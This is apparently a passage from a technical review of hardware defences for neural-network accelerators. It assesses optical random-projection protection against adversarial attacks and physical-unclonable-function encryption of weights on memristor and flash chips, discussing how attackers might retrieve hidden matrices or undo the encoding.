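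$$y = \sum_j |u_j|^2 x_j + 2\sum_{j<k} \mathrm{Re}(u_j u_k^*)\,x_j x_k,$$

where uⱼ are the entries of one row of U and the star denotes the complex conjugate. The unknowns now appear in pairs. Ordinary regression still works if the attacker treats every product as a separate unknown, but a layer with 512 inputs then has 131,328 unknowns per output instead of 512. Phase retrieval algorithms solve for the entries of U directly, which takes less data but is a harder, nonlinear problem.

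Cappelli and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot retrieve U precisely enough when the layer is large. For 10,000 inputs and 100,000 outputs, the fastest method they knew took 72 minutes to reach a relative error of 32 per cent, and they estimate that reaching 8 per cent would take 19 hours. With a million inputs and a million outputs, storing the matrix alone takes about 8 terabytes. The operator can also make an earlier measurement of U useless by switching to a new random matrix, for example by changing the light's wavelength, and then retraining only the classifier. Reprogramming a crossbar also changes its programming errors, but not its target weights.

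The white-box tests, however, used a real co-processor with only 512 inputs and 8,000 outputs. By the paper's own scaling rule, retrieval at this size would take about 12 seconds for an error of 32 per cent and about three minutes for 8 per cent, apart from fixed overheads. Even the 32 per cent error may be small enough for a useful attack, because the earlier formula for a linear layer implies that an attack with random errors of that size keeps 95 per cent of its effect. The optical layer is not linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it casts doubt on the claim that the precision is insufficient.

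Cappelli and colleagues attacked their own defence in two ways. One attack bypassed the optical layer with the random projection used in training. The other used backward pass differentiable approximation, replacing the rounding to zeros and ones with a smooth function and U with a different random matrix. Under these attacks, the protected network kept 20 to 40 percentage points more accuracy than an ordinary one, and the second attack was no better than the first.

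They attacked the network with an unrelated random matrix rather than a retrieved one. The random matrix contains no information about U, so its failure is weak evidence about how an attacker who has measured the layer would do. The approximations that worked for Athalye and colleagues closely matched the operation they replaced.

The follow-up study *ROPUST* (Cappelli, Launay and colleagues, 2021) addressed part of this gap. It simulated attackers who knew a given share of U's columns with a given precision, and found that robustness collapsed abruptly once they knew enough. Even crude knowledge seemed sufficient. It then tested numerically how much a leading retrieval algorithm would reveal about U, and concluded that the algorithm would only partly reduce robustness. The paper's explanation is that the algorithm finds a matrix that reproduces the outputs well but may differ from U.

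A difference between the retrieved matrix and U may matter less than it appears to. Multiplying a whole row of U by the same phase factor changes every entry in that row, but not the brightness or its derivative. More generally, any matrix that gives the right brightness for every input of zeros and ones also gives the right derivative of the formula above. *ROPUST* used the retrieved matrix only in place of U's transpose in the backward pass, so an attacker who used it to model the complete optical layer might succeed more often.

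An attacker who doesn't know the weights can still use attacks that don't need gradients. In simulations by Cappelli and colleagues, the strongest of these attacks fooled the protected network on 70 per cent of CIFAR-10 images within 15,000 queries, compared with 100 per cent for the ordinary network.

### Scrambled weights on a resistive memory chip

An ordinary crossbar must store its weights in a form it can compute with, so anyone who reads the devices can copy the network. *Physical unclonable in-memory computing for simultaneous protecting private data and deep learning* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents RePACK, a scheme that encodes the stored data using a key from a physical unclonable function. This is a circuit whose response depends on random manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce in a second chip. Yue and colleagues built the function from resistive memory and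 tested the system on a 40-nanometre in-memory computing chip.

RePACK protects the weights, the inputs and the network's structure, so an attacker cannot interpret readings from inside the chip. An attacker who reads the devices, or fits a matrix to the encoded signals, gets scrambled weights and must undo the encoding before using them in a proxy network.

Yue and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try 5.77 × 10⁷⁵ possibilities for a core with 128 columns. This is the number of ways to choose 128 items out of 256, and it is too many to search. But the figure assumes blind guessing, and an attacker with a leaked copy of the trained model can compare the readings with that copy. If the code mainly rearranges columns, matching 128 measured columns to 128 known ones takes 16,384 comparisons, and programming errors of a few per cent would rarely cause a mismatch. RePACK should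 therefore be much stronger against someone who wants to steal an unknown model than against someone who already has the model and wants to measure the chip's errors.

Peking University, where much of the team works, reports that the scheme adds no clock cycles and has low hardware overhead, though its announcement gives no figures for area or energy. The key has to stay the same for the life of the chip, since a wrong bit could garble the weights. According to the university, a test of about 144,000 bits found no errors after 100 million reads.

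Much of the other recent work also aims to prevent copying. *Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (2025) transforms one-bit weights with a key from a physical unclonable function, and accuracy falls below 15 per cent without the key. *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) combines a keyed permutation with extra columns that serve as a watermark, so the owner can prove where leaked weights came from. *Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory* (Park, Koo and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the optical defence. It gives one layer of a flash memory chip random conductances unique to that chip, and trains the network without backpropagation.

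Zhong, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Research on Memristors in Hardware Security*, point out that keeping secret keys on the chip does not by itself protect against power, electromagnetic or timing attacks, which use information the chip leaks while it computes. The key's source can also have weaknesses. In a large crossbar, the voltage lost along the wires depends on a device's position, which adds a regular pattern to responses that should be random. Zhong and colleagues warn that an attacker could use machine learning to detect this pattern from a limited number of responses.
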